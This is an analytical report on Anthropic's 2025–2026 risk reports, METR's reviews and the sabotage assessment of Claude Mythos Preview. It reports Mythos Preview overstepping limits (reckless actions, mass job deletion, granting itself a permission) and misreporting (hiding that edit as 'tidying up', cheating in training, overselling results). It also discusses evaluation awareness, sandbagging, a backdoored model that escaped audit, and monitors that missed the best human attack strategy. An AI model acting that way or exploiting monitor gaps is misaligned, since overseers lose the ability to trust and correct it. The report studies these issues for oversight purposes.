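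This assumption may well have been false from the start. Anthropic's staff had the evidence all along, and a specific question from outside the company brought it to light within about two months. METR's checks also had limits. It planned to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. It also couldn't publish the answers, so readers can see METR's questions but not most of what it learned.

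### Periodic reports under version 3

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made risk reports, until then an experiment, a regular requirement. Anthropic had to publish one every three to six months, covering every model it offered to the public. Each report also had to cover any internal model that posed significant risks beyond those of the public models, including at least any model doing large-scale research with full autonomy.

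The policy also required Anthropic to publish outside this calendar in two cases. If it released a model that it judged significantly more capable than those in the last report, it had to publish a discussion of how the model affected the analysis. It had to do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model fell within the rules. Because the 30 days ran from that determination and not from the day staff started using the model, the public could wait more than ten weeks after first use if Anthropic took six weeks to decide.

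Each new report also had to describe noteworthy changes in safeguards since the last one, including temporary lapses, and explain how they affected the risk. Readers would need this information to work out when an earlier risk rating stopped being valid. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counted the periodic reports among the parts of the new policy that seemed to matter most, but described the policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Outsiders can check whether a report appears on time, but it is much harder for them to check whether Anthropic has correctly judged a model to be "significantly more capable".

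### Absolute and marginal risk

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones went ahead. Its reports therefore had to make clear which kind of risk they measured.

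Version 3 requires every report to assess absolute risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. It requires a comparison with competitors only if the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to it. Such a report also needs approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if that argument plays a major role. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the reports as assessing both overall and marginal risk. In February Anthropic did assess both, and it judged that each of the four harms had the same rating on either measure.

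The two measures can come apart considerably, as an invented example shows. Suppose five developers each offer a model and an attacker asks all five for help. One developer's model gives useful help with probability 10%, independently of the others. Its marginal risk is the amount by which it raises the attacker's chance of getting help from at least one model. If each of the four rivals' models helps with probability *q*, that amount is

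0.1 × (1 − *q*)⁴.

| Chance that each rival's model helps | Attacker's chance without the developer's model | Attacker's chance with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 13.5% | 9.6 points |
| 10% | 34.4% | 41.0% | 6.6 points |
| 50% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 0.6 points |

The developer's own model is the same in every row, but its marginal risk is lowest when the rivals are careless and the attacker is almost certain to succeed. If the rivals then improved their filters until each model helped only 1% of the time, the marginal risk would rise about fifteenfold, and a rating based on the earlier figure would be out of date.

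The absolute risk, calculated as if all five developers offered a model like this one, is 41% in all three rows. It doesn't change when rivals alter their filters, but it does depend on the number of developers, and ten would raise it to 65%. Because it describes a hypothetical industry, it doesn't measure how much danger the real one poses.

A developer that relies on a marginal rating should therefore have triggers for what its competitors do, such as when a rival releases a stronger model or changes its safeguards. Anthropic's February lists of what could invalidate its ratings included no such triggers. The omission mattered little as long as the absolute and marginal ratings were the same, but it would matter a great deal if Anthropic later rated the absolute risk as high and went ahead because its own share was small.

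### The 13 claims behind the February sabotage rating

Of Anthropic's four ratings in February, only the one for sabotage came with a table that paired the claims it depended on with circumstances that would undermine them. With its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, which it later corrected, Anthropic listed seven things it monitored, such as changes in the number of possible attackers and whether its filters worked the same way on different platforms, but it set no level at which it would reopen the rating. For automated research, it promised more comprehensive reports if it became less confident about the model's limits. For novel weapons, it described plans for better tests. That rating had "substantial uncertainty", so it arguably needed a list the most.

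The sabotage table again had 13 rows. In the version below, "measure" marks rows that someone with access to the company's records could settle mostly by counting or testing, and "judge" marks the rest.

| Claim | Example of what would undermine it | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited every widely used model | A newly fine-tuned model goes into wide use, unless the extra training took less than 5% of the original fine-tuning computation and staff expect no real change | Measure |
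| Tests of sabotage skills would reveal dangerous ones | A new method cuts the failure rate on any test to less than half that of Opus 4.6 | Measure |
| Monitoring gives people a view of the model's behaviour | Fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful view of it in a setting where sabotage is possible | Measure |
| The model can't defeat the safeguards around it | It scores more than 60% on SHADE-Arena | Measure |
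| Progress is gradual | Fivefold more reinforcement learning than the previous model, or gains in earlier training worth a fivefold increase in computation | Measure |
| Anthropic knows of no dangerous, persistent goals | An audit reports "major new concerning findings" | Judge |
| The audit would find such goals | A model trained to misbehave gets past the whole audit, or an audited model attempts something egregious | Judge |
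| The model's abilities don't undermine the audit | Its reasoning improves on Opus 4.6 by at least three months of progress, or far more of it becomes unreadable to people | Judge |
| The model isn't hiding its abilities | Its results on risky tasks peak early in fine-tuning and then decline without an innocent explanation | Judge |
| People take part in critical safety and security research | Models do nearly all the work in one area, and no expert reviews it closely enough | Judge |
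| Secret weaknesses are hard to plant in the company's software | A model of similar ability plants one undetected | Judge |
| The model's weights are hard to steal | A model of similar ability copies them out | Judge |
| No major government relies heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions | Credible evidence that one relies on any language model in this way | Judge |

Even the rows marked "measure" need some interpretation. The exemption is only 5% because small amounts of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour considerably, and Anthropic wanted to audit nearly every new version. Computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to behaviour, which is presumably why staff must also have good reason to expect no change. The wording leaves unclear whether successive small changes are added together, as ten patches of 4% each would total 40% of the original fine-tuning.

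The halving rule can be lenient, as Opus 4's pilot results show. In its best condition, Opus 4 failed 74% of the time, so a new method would have had to bring failures below 37%, and successes above 63%, to set off the trigger. In the condition where it never succeeded, its success rate could have risen to 49% without setting off the trigger. The rule is much stricter for a strong model. If a model already succeeds 90% of the time, a rise to just over 95% is enough.

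The threshold of 25 staff stays the same however much the model is used. If 25 people each read 40 records of the model's work a day, they would see 10% of 10,000 daily records but only 1% of 100,000. A trigger based on the share of work that people examine would detect this drop.

The 60% score on SHADE-Arena is the clearest threshold in the table. Anthropic said that a higher score would "clearly be reason for concern", but also that no single test could settle whether the safeguards were still adequate. A score of 55% therefore does not show that they are. METR later learned from Anthropic that the company's SHADE-Arena experiments on Opus 4.6 had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's score. METR also expected that additional training could bring out higher scores. The first problem would make the reported score too high and the second would make it too low, and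 nobody has published an estimate of the size of either.

The trigger of three months' progress depends mostly on judgement. Anthropic defined it by the rate of progress in early 2025, so if models improved twice as fast in 2026, they would reach it in about six weeks. Someone also has to judge how many months of progress the test results represent. In February 2026 Anthropic was working on a related measure of how much more computation an older model would need to match a newer one, but it called this work early-stage and had low confidence in the results.

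A numerical threshold would probably not be useful for some of the other judgements. If an audited model tries to sabotage an experiment, nobody should wait for a second attempt before acting. Without a number, though, staff have to decide what counts as "major" or "egregious" when a release may already be waiting. They could reduce this problem by agreeing on a few worked examples in advance.

The February table also lists no owners, and most rows don't specify what Anthropic would do, or how quickly, if a claim failed. It has no equivalent of Anthropic's note in the pilot that an improvement in reasoning much larger than the three-month trigger would require a full revision and re-approval of the report. The rules in version 3 fill part of this gap for new models, but not for a discovery about an existing one.

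### What changed between the two lists

The pilot and the February report each listed 13 claims, but the lists differed. In February Anthropic added the claim about safeguards, with its 60% trigger, and dropped the claim that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale. The pilot had included the dropped claim because another developer might have weaker protections against sabotage. By February Anthropic expected other frontier developers to make substantial use of Opus 4.6 in some cases, so the claim would have been hard to maintain. If Anthropic dropped the claim for that reason, it would have been better to record that the assumption had failed or weakened and explain why the rating still held.

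Anthropic also made one trigger less sensitive. In the pilot, "new concerning findings" from an audit would undermine the report if they were relevant to the listed forms of sabotage. By February, the findings had to be "major".

The rating also doesn't reflect some changes between the two reports. Both reports consider the danger that a model used throughout a government might slant the information that reaches decision-makers, and both grade the factors that make this unlikely.

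| Factor | Pilot, October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no tendency to do this | Strong | Strong |
| Governments give the model limited powers | Strong | Moderate |
| Someone would notice | Moderate | Weak |

Anthropic judged that two of the three protections had weakened, but the overall rating stayed at "very low but not negligible". The argument now relied mostly on the first factor, and therefore on the alignment audit. Readers could discover this only by comparing the two reports, because the February table still contained the same claim about governments.

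### Fixed and moving baselines

The fivefold trigger compares each new model with the one before it. Suppose Anthropic trains a successor to Opus 4.6 with three times as much reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and then a second successor with three times as much again. Neither step reaches fivefold, so the trigger never goes off, although the second successor has had nine times as much of this training as Opus 4.6. In general, if each of *n* steps is just below a threshold of *k*, the total increase can approach

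*k*ⁿ.

Three 4.9-fold increases in a row would multiply the training by about 118. A trigger that compared every model with Opus 4.6 would have gone off at the second threefold increase, or after one 4.9-fold increase followed by almost any further increase. The daily comparison of CodeBot's refusals had the same weakness.

Comparing each new model with the previous one has a legitimate purpose. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, a separate document that preceded the full February report, argues that the model is probably safe partly because the company has long experience with its similar predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. This argument depends on each model differing only slightly from the last, which the comparison tests. The comparison cannot show whether many small changes have together moved the models outside the range in which the audit and the safeguards work.

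The February table has triggers for that too, including the SHADE-Arena score and three months of progress in reasoning beyond Opus 4.6, which both use fixed standards. But the reasoning trigger needs a judgement about what three months of progress looks like, while the amount of training is relatively easy to count. It would be simple to add a row that compares the amount of training with that of Opus 4.6 as well as that of the latest model.

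Fixed baselines also move eventually. In the pilot, Anthropic measured three months of progress from Opus 4, and in February it measured from Opus 4.6. Changing the baseline is reasonable if the company has thoroughly reassessed the risk in between, because the new baseline then marks when someone last checked the whole argument. If the reassessment mostly relies on continuity with the previous model, the fixed baseline has the same weakness as the moving one, only over a longer period. Claude Mythos Preview was the first serious test of the February baselines.

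### METR's two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic had promised a sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, explaining that it didn't want to depend on difficult, subjective decisions about whether a model had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It sent the Opus 4.6 report to METR on 11 February 2026, received a draft review on 25 February, and returned a revised report on 3 March.

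METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the report as METR first received it, and a second review under the same title covers the revision. METR (2026) recommended reading the first review, because people who read only the second would see just the objections that Anthropic hadn't managed to answer, and might think the original report had been stronger than it was.

| Claim | METR on the 11 February version | METR on the 3 March version |
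|---|---|---|
| The risk is very low but not negligible | Agree | Agree |
| Current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, persistent goals | Mostly agree | Agree |
| The audit found no evidence of such goals | Agree | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from the audit | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Its limits make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards | Agree | Agree |
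| The rating also covers later models that meet the conditions | Mostly agree | Mostly agree |

After the revision, METR removed two significant objections and six minor ones, along with one that the two sides had already resolved privately. The first significant objection was that Anthropic had looked for the origins of dangerous goals almost entirely in reinforcement learning, when other stages of training might also produce them. The second was that Anthropic hadn't said clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage. One minor objection was that Anthropic had considered how bad behaviour might spread between copies of the model inside the company, but not outside it.

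METR also softened another objection. In the first review, it wrote that Opus 4.6 differed enough from Opus 4.5 in scale and training that the older model's good behaviour gave no strong assurance about the newer one. In the second, it wrote only that the differences were "plausibly" large enough for this to be true. This still left some doubt about Anthropic's argument from continuity, even from one model to the next.

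The largest disagreement didn't change. METR thought that Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of the audit's invented scenarios as artificial, and that the results weren't very informative without a study of how this affected its behaviour. Anthropic itself had already excluded two models from the pilot's rating partly because of this ability, known as evaluation awareness. METR also pointed to misbehaviour that it and others had seen, such as cheating on METR's own programming tasks. These incidents were not severe, but METR thought the audit might have missed others.

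METR also thought Anthropic had too little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. The main evidence was the survey in which none of 16 staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR noted that three of them had first said this was likely and two that it was already possible, and that all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. Anthropic had not described the follow-up in enough detail for METR to tell whether they had misunderstood the question at first or felt some pressure to reconsider.

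In both reviews, METR asked Anthropic to restore the claim about other developers using Claude at scale. It rated the omission a significant issue because the argument against sabotage risk at other AI companies would be substantially weaker if those companies relied heavily on the model. This was METR's only objection to the list of conditions, and the revised report did not address it.

METR was not fully independent, because Anthropic could veto publication of its reviews. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and the only change it obtained was to the wording of one minor point about training. METR said it wanted future agreements to let the company remove confidential information but not block a review.

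METR added that it was more confident in its agreement because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A record that short is weak evidence about rare disasters, and a new model doesn't have even that on the day of its release.

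## Claude Mythos Preview as a test of the February assessment, February to April 2026

Anthropic's February risk report took effect on 24 February 2026. The same day, the company's staff began using an early version of a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published its assessment of the new model's sabotage risk six weeks later, on 7 April, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026).

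According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a longer document of test results published with the update, Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic therefore offered it only to a few partners, for defensive security work. But Anthropic's own staff used the model heavily, so a sabotage rating based on Opus 4.6 no longer described the model that mattered most inside the company.

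### The dispute over coverage

In the February report, Anthropic wrote that it had considered all its models, "including those we run only internally". It based the sabotage rating on Opus 4.6, which it described as its most capable model and the one its staff used most. Some readers later objected that the report should have covered Mythos Preview too.

The policy required a risk report to cover an internal model only if Anthropic had determined that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic may not have reached that view by 24 February, since staff had barely started using the model. But early signs from training had already given it enough cause for concern to arrange a special review before giving staff wide access, which it had never done before. Sabotage risk can also arise before a public release. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling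 Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from 2 April, this risk is likely to apply mostly to systems that major AI companies use extensively themselves in the near term.

The shared date is weak evidence that Anthropic was avoiding the rule, because a company that wanted to keep the model out of the report could have waited another day before giving staff access.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the April update met the policy's 30-day deadline, which ran from Anthropic's decision that the model fell within the rules, because the update doesn't give the date of that decision. If Anthropic decided on 24 February, the deadline was 26 March and the update was 12 days late, but if it decided on 8 March or later, the update was on time. The update also doesn't explain why the February report left the model out. Anthropic instead presented the new assessment as the one its policy requires when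 it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report.

A stated cut-off date would settle much of this. For example, the August report covered events up to 15 July, so readers can tell that it wouldn't cover a model staff first used on 20 July. A cut-off shows readers which period still needs an assessment, though it doesn't make the rating more current.

### The 24-hour review

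Before giving staff wide access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent 24 hours on an alignment review, a check for harmful tendencies in the model, to gain assurance that it would not damage internal systems. The early version passed, but Anthropic later admitted that it had not been aware of the level of risk at that point. It had seen the model cheat during training to score well on some tasks, but couldn't tell how this would carry over to real work.

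The most concerning behaviour appeared later, outside Anthropic's tests, when staff used the model for complex internal work. The model occasionally ignored instructions and took reckless steps to get past technical obstacles. Twice it accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. An automated monitor flagged both incidents, but a later filtering stage did not pass them on to a person, probably because it focused on more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

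In rare cases the model also seemed to hide what it had done. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version that inserted code into a file to give itself a permission it shouldn't have had, then removed the code and called this tidying up. All the severe incidents involved early versions. Anthropic responded by adding training tasks that penalised such behaviour.

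A one-day review was unlikely to find the rarest of these problems. Anthropic's monitoring found dishonesty about such actions in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's responses, or two in a million. At that rate, reviewers would have to read about 1.5 million ordinary responses (3/0.000002) for a 95% chance of seeing one example. They can improve their chances by testing situations likely to elicit misbehavior, but they have to guess which situations matter. The review could reasonably have caught a blatantly dangerous model. To find rarer problems, Anthropic had to monitor the model in use, which exposed its systems before it knew what to look for.

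### The February claims applied to Mythos Preview

In February, Anthropic said its sabotage rating would also cover later models if 13 claims still held. The April update has no claim-by-claim check like the one Anthropic did for Opus 4.1 in the pilot, but an outsider can use its evidence to attempt one.

| February claim | Evidence by April | Was the trigger met? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited every widely used model | Wide internal use began after a 24-hour review, before the full assessment | Arguably |
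| Tests of sabotage skills would reveal dangerous ones | Better prompts did not significantly raise the model's score on SHADE-Arena | No, on that test |
| Monitoring gives people a view of the model's behaviour | The update doesn't say how many staff have such a view | Can't check |
| The model can't defeat the safeguards around it | Low scores on SHADE-Arena, including about 3.8% with long written reasoning; the trigger was 60% | No |
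| Progress is gradual | A larger jump than between earlier releases, but no figures for the amount of training | Can't check |
| Anthropic knows of no dangerous, persistent goals | No such goals found, but some reckless actions and rare cover-ups | Depends on what counts as "major" |
| The audit would find such goals | The audit missed a model that Anthropic had trained to misbehave | Yes |
| The model's abilities don't undermine the audit | Capability gains above the previous trend | Very probably |
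| The model isn't hiding its abilities | Anthropic thought this unlikely to have distorted its tests but couldn't rule it out | Can't check |
| People take part in critical safety and security research | Anthropic reported that people still review the model's work in every critical area | No, by Anthropic's account |
| Secret weaknesses are hard to plant in the company's software | Anthropic reported no successful case | No known case |
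| The model's weights are hard to steal | Anthropic reported no successful case | No known case |
| No major government relies heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions | The update left out risks from use outside the company | Can't check |

The clearest failure came when Anthropic tested its audit on a model it had deliberately trained to insert bugs into code. The model did this only after people had used it in several sessions that shared a memory file, and the audit did not detect it. In February, Anthropic had listed almost exactly this result as something that would undermine the rating.

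Several things may make this result less worrying. The exercise may not have included every part of the audit, and the audit had caught the misaligned models in all three earlier exercises. Anthropic's monitoring also detected the model's harmful behaviour, and its training monitors flagged the data that had caused that behaviour. But Anthropic had not trained this model to hide its behaviour, and a model that tried to would probably be harder to catch.

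Mythos Preview very probably also met the trigger of three months' progress in reasoning, given how far it outperformed Opus 4.6. The trigger of a fivefold increase in training would be easier to measure, but outsiders can't check it without Anthropic's figures. The model did not come close to the SHADE-Arena threshold, which outsiders can check.

One failed claim was enough to stop the February rating from automatically covering the new model, and Anthropic wrote a new assessment. However, the April update contains no list of claims and triggers. Instead, Anthropic warned that a wide range of discoveries could invalidate important parts of its argument for the next models, and said it would likely redo the analysis for training runs that might change the result. The warning is fair, but it gives outsiders much less to check than the February table did.

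### How Anthropic reached "very low, but higher than for previous models"

Anthropic divided the risk into the chance that the model would attempt sabotage and the chance that an attempt would succeed. It judged Mythos Preview to be both its best-aligned model so far and a greater risk than any earlier one. Both judgements can be true. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model takes harmful shortcuts half as often per task, but staff give it three times as many tasks and each shortcut is twice as likely to cause damage. The expected damage is then 0.5 × 3 × 2, or three times as high.

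Anthropic kept its central claim that the model probably had no dangerous goals that persisted across situations. It gave less weight to experience with earlier models, because the jump from Opus 4.6 was so large. It also largely stopped arguing that the model lacked the necessary skills. Mythos Preview might be able to carry out every task in the six sabotage scenarios Anthropic considered if it had enough computation, no monitoring and the chance to retry. Anthropic still argued that the model could not do these things reliably and in secret. That argument was weaker than it had been for earlier models, which had almost never completed a SHADE-Arena side task undetected while writing out long reasoning.

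Anthropic therefore had to rely more on monitoring. It had improved its monitoring, and automated monitors now covered most of the work the model did as an agent inside the company. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat them. The monitors were good at catching some kinds of attack, but they caught roughly 0% of attacks using the best human-devised strategy. Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit such gaps because it didn't know about them and couldn't practise against the monitors. When asked to guess the monitoring system's main weaknesses, the model did not name the ones that most worried Anthropic.

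Anthropic acknowledged that its protections relied "to a significant extent on security by obscurity". They depend on the model not knowing their weaknesses, an assumption that could fail quickly, for instance if a description of the weaknesses leaked into a later model's training data. Anthropic removed the details from the public version to prevent this, but set no trigger for revisiting the assumption.

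Anthropic also argued that a model that attacked at all would probably attack more than once, which would give the monitors several chances. Suppose the model has *n* good opportunities and attacks on each with probability *p*, independently. The chance of exactly one attack is

*np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1),

which is highest when *p* is 1/*n*. For large *n* it is then about 37%. Anthropic concluded that even a model that wanted to attack exactly once would more often attack either never or at least twice. This is correct, but "never" accounts for another 37%, leaving only 26% for two or more attacks. Among the cases with any attack, the model attacks just once in about 58% (37/63). The calculation therefore doesn't show that monitors would usually get a second chance, although a model that attacked more often would give them one.

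Anthropic listed 21 protections across the six scenarios and graded 11 moderate, 10 weak and none strong. In February it had graded the model's lack of any tendency to mislead governments as strong, but in April it graded the model's lack of a tendency towards sabotage as moderate at best. Several moderate protections can still make a risk very low, but a single ability, such as hiding intentions, would help a model get past both the audit and the monitors.

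The update also disclosed an error that predated the February report. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's trial-and-error training episodes, the scoring software had access to the model's written reasoning. METR had asked about this kind of training pressure in 2025. The same error had affected Opus 4.6, so any part of the February argument that relied on Opus 4.6's reasoning being free of this pressure was wrong from the start. Anthropic didn't know how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

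### The corrections of 10 April

Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publishing it. Anthropic had originally written that it believed it had "an achievable path" to keeping risks low. In the corrected version, it claimed only an achievable path to "significant improvement" for at least the kinds of alignment failure it had identified in Mythos Preview. It also narrowed its statement that it saw no fundamental barriers to success, applying it only to "current and near-future capability levels".

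Anthropic also corrected its description of how well the monitors used during training detect cheating. It had reported that they caught about 90% of the examples it tried. The figure stayed the same, but Anthropic now explained that it came from testing one key component, although the original wording had implied a test of the whole system. It no longer called the set of examples "diverse" and said that the other test data came from earlier research papers.

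None of the corrections changed the rating. The changelog gives their date and identifies the corrected sections, which is better than silently replacing the file. But it doesn't quote the old wording, so readers need a copy of the original to see how much stronger its claims were.

### When a model recognises a test

An alignment assessment assumes that a model behaves in tests as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness can make this assumption false, even if the tests are otherwise well designed.

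Many researchers look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning, where it may remark that a scenario looks artificial. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which are meant to detect what a model is representing internally. Transformer reported that these tools indicated the model suspected a test in about 29% of the transcripts from behavioural testing without writing this down, so an assessor who relied on the written reasoning would have missed all of these cases. The 29% is an estimate from imperfect tools, and it doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour in any of those transcripts.

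It also matters which tests the model recognises. Suppose assessors run 1,000 tests, 100 of which offer a chance to sabotage something important, and the model recognises 290. If those 290 are random, about 71 of the important tests still show its ordinary behaviour. If they include all 100 important tests, the assessors learn nothing about how the model would behave when the stakes are real. The second case is a serious possibility because dramatic scenarios are often the hardest to make realistic.

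To find out whether the model's recognition of tests affected the results, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with that recognition and ran tests again. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This is somewhat reassuring about sabotage, but Anthropic had no direct evidence that the method would expose a model that behaved well only in tests. It also didn't use the method in its most realistic tests, some of which gave the model real tools and copies of the company's code.

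UK AISI has the same problem. It found that every model it tested could reliably tell its test scenarios from real use when prompted, though a model that can do this when asked doesn't necessarily think about it unprompted. Neither Mythos Preview nor a later model, Opus 4.7, spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in the institute's tests, but the institute couldn't rule out that they behaved well because they knew they were being tested.

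### How much a good assessment proves

Anthropic concluded from its assessment, with moderate confidence, that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, questioned whether the assessment would have detected a consistently misaligned model. Redwood regards current assessments as weak evidence but doesn't consider this critical yet, because it thinks models at this level are unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

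The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had raised a similar objection to Anthropic's assessment of Claude 4, asking whether a deceptive model would have produced the same results. Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose that, before the assessment, there is a 2% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, that a safe model always passes, and that the assessment catches a share *c* of misaligned ones. After a pass, the chance that the model is misaligned is

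0.02(1 − *c*) / (0.02(1 − *c*) + 0.98).

If the assessment catches 90% of misaligned models, a pass reduces the chance that the model is misaligned from 2% to about 0.2%. If it catches only 20%, a pass reduces the chance only to 1.6%, and nearly all the reassurance comes from the starting estimate of 2%. That estimate depends on experience with weaker models, so it becomes less reliable with each large jump in ability.

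Anthropic had several reasons to think its assessment of Mythos Preview would catch more than a few problems. The assessment included monitored internal work. This was real use, so the model's good behaviour there could not have come merely from recognising an artificial test. Anthropic also thought the model was too bad at keeping secrets to hide dangerous goals throughout the assessment. In one test, researchers gave it a password and told it never to reveal it, but another model often extracted the password in a long conversation. Mythos Preview also couldn't reliably choose the best moments for covert action. Under realistic conditions, it failed to keep its misbehaviour to a chosen low rate that might have let it avoid detection.

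The evidence on secrecy has a weakness that is hard to remove, because a deceptive model might deliberately do badly on a test of deception. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on both the password test and the test of rare actions, which surprised Anthropic. The company still thought deliberate failure unlikely, partly because results on the secret side tasks had improved in a plausible way from one generation to the next. The tests may also understate a model's ability to keep secrets, because the secret is written into its instructions and is easier to let slip.

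In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi argued that fairly simple strategies would get a misaligned model through every test, if it could arrive at them in training without anyone noticing. Zvi thought the model that Anthropic's audit had missed confirmed this, but was still confident that Anthropic was right about Mythos Preview itself. The critics mostly accept that the immediate danger was low, but they disagree with Anthropic about how much the assessment contributes to the case for that.

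Even without hidden goals, a model can behave worse on difficult work than its test results suggest. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversold their results and invented nonsensical excuses for stopping early. The author bases these impressions mainly on using Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and acknowledges that unusually demanding tasks probably made the problems more common or more visible.

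The strongest part of Anthropic's case is the evidence from real internal use, which had already revealed behaviour that its tests missed. But that evidence covers only the ways staff have used the model so far. Anthropic acknowledged that a new internal tool could bring out behaviour nobody had seen, as it could have done with the bug-inserting model. Yet the update names only a new training run as likely to prompt a new analysis, and staff can connect a model to a new tool without retraining it.

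## An unprotected platform and a corrected rating, April to August 2026

Anthropic wrote a new assessment of Mythos Preview because the model was obviously new. Nothing similar prompted it to recheck the filters it had introduced in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Those filters did not run on one group of platforms until April 2026.

### Filters and logs switched off together

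On a human-feedback platform, people talk to a model or rate its answers, and the developer uses their judgements to train it. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's platforms during the eleven months without filters and generated about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating a fixed set of answers.

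The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the filters' blocking and their logging, so no suspicious conversation reached a reviewer. If only the blocking had failed, the logs would have listed the harmful requests that got through, and someone might have noticed. With both off, the logs looked the same as if nobody had asked anything harmful.

Neither The Next Web nor *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, explains how Anthropic found the gap, which matters for judging the company's other safeguards. If a routine check found it, the check works but can take eleven months. If an engineer came across it by chance, the discovery is no evidence that the checks work. Anthropic also learned in April of a separate incident in which contractors obtained unauthorised access to its models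 on the same platforms. Investigating that incident may have led staff to the setting, but neither account connects the two.

### The two assumptions that failed

The February rating of "very low but not negligible" for known chemical and biological weapons assumed that everyone using Anthropic's stronger models was either subject to the filters or had passed Anthropic's vetting. Anthropic had tightened that vetting in November 2025, when it stopped exempting whole organisations from the filters and began exempting only employees who could show a need. The feedback platforms gave unfiltered access to about five times as many people as the February exemptions did outside government, and Anthropic had counted none of them.

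The second assumption was that the outside vendors who supplied these people would keep threat actors out. In August, Anthropic wrote that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". In CB-1, the less demanding of Anthropic's two weapons scenarios, the attackers are individuals or small groups with limited resources. Anthropic added in a footnote that, before April 2026, such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. A job in red-teaming, deliberately trying to get harmful answers out of a model, would have given them the access they needed.

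Anthropic probably never wrote down the assumption about vendors. By its own account, the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so its assessors had no reason to ask who could use them. Both assumptions were false from the start. The rating relied on them, and so did Anthropic's announcement of its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, when the filters were already missing from these platforms.

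The February report considered the possibility that the filters would stop working for a time. Anthropic said it would treat such a period as somewhat worse than one in which a highly effective jailbreak (a way of getting past the filters) was publicly available. It expected filter failures to be rare and such jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. However, the filters on the feedback platforms were off every day for eleven months.

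### What the look-back found

Anthropic still had transcripts of the conversations, so it could search them afterwards. It used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to go through every message people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Who produced the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
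| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | Not stated |
| People doing deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a few conversations could have had either a harmless or harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

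The search is fairly good evidence against the prolonged misuse that worried Anthropic most. Suppose the model notices only half of all harmful messages. If a person sends 20 and the model judges each one independently, the chance that it misses them all is

0.5^20,

or about one in a million. The real chance would be higher, because a model that misses one carefully worded question will probably miss others like it. But for a person who needs only one answer, the chance of escaping the search is 50%.

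Anthropic could estimate how much the search missed by testing it on conversations already known to be harmful, and the red-teaming exercises should supply plenty of these. For example, if testers held 500 conversations about biological weapons and the search flagged 378 of them, it would be missing about a quarter. The Next Web's account of the review doesn't give such a figure.

The red-teaming transcripts are also the weakest part of the result. Anthropic had reason to expect harmful questions in them, since the testers' job was to ask such questions. But Anthropic said a threat actor could have used a red-teaming job as a way in, and that person's questions would have looked like ordinary work. Finding no misuse in 30 randomly chosen transcripts suggests that the true share is below about 10%, which could still mean some 35 cases among the 378. Even reading all of them might not settle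 the matter, because a transcript doesn't show why someone asked a question.

### Does a short conversation matter?

The argument from short conversations is weaker than it looks, because short conversations limit how much help a person can get at one sitting but not the total over several months. The 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 each. Some people probably had far more than others, but many must have had enough access to return to a subject repeatedly.

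Zvi also disputes the idea that a threat actor needs sustained help. Someone planning an attack may be stuck on only one or a few steps, in which case a single conversation could make a substantial difference. Anthropic had acknowledged in February that it wasn't confident about this point.

An Anthropic experiment gives some evidence for each side. Participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with access to Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Two days of access therefore helped considerably, but all the participants still made critical mistakes that would have stopped them. This supports Anthropic's view that brief help from that model would not have been enough. It is less reassuring about the stronger models Anthropic released later in the eleven months.

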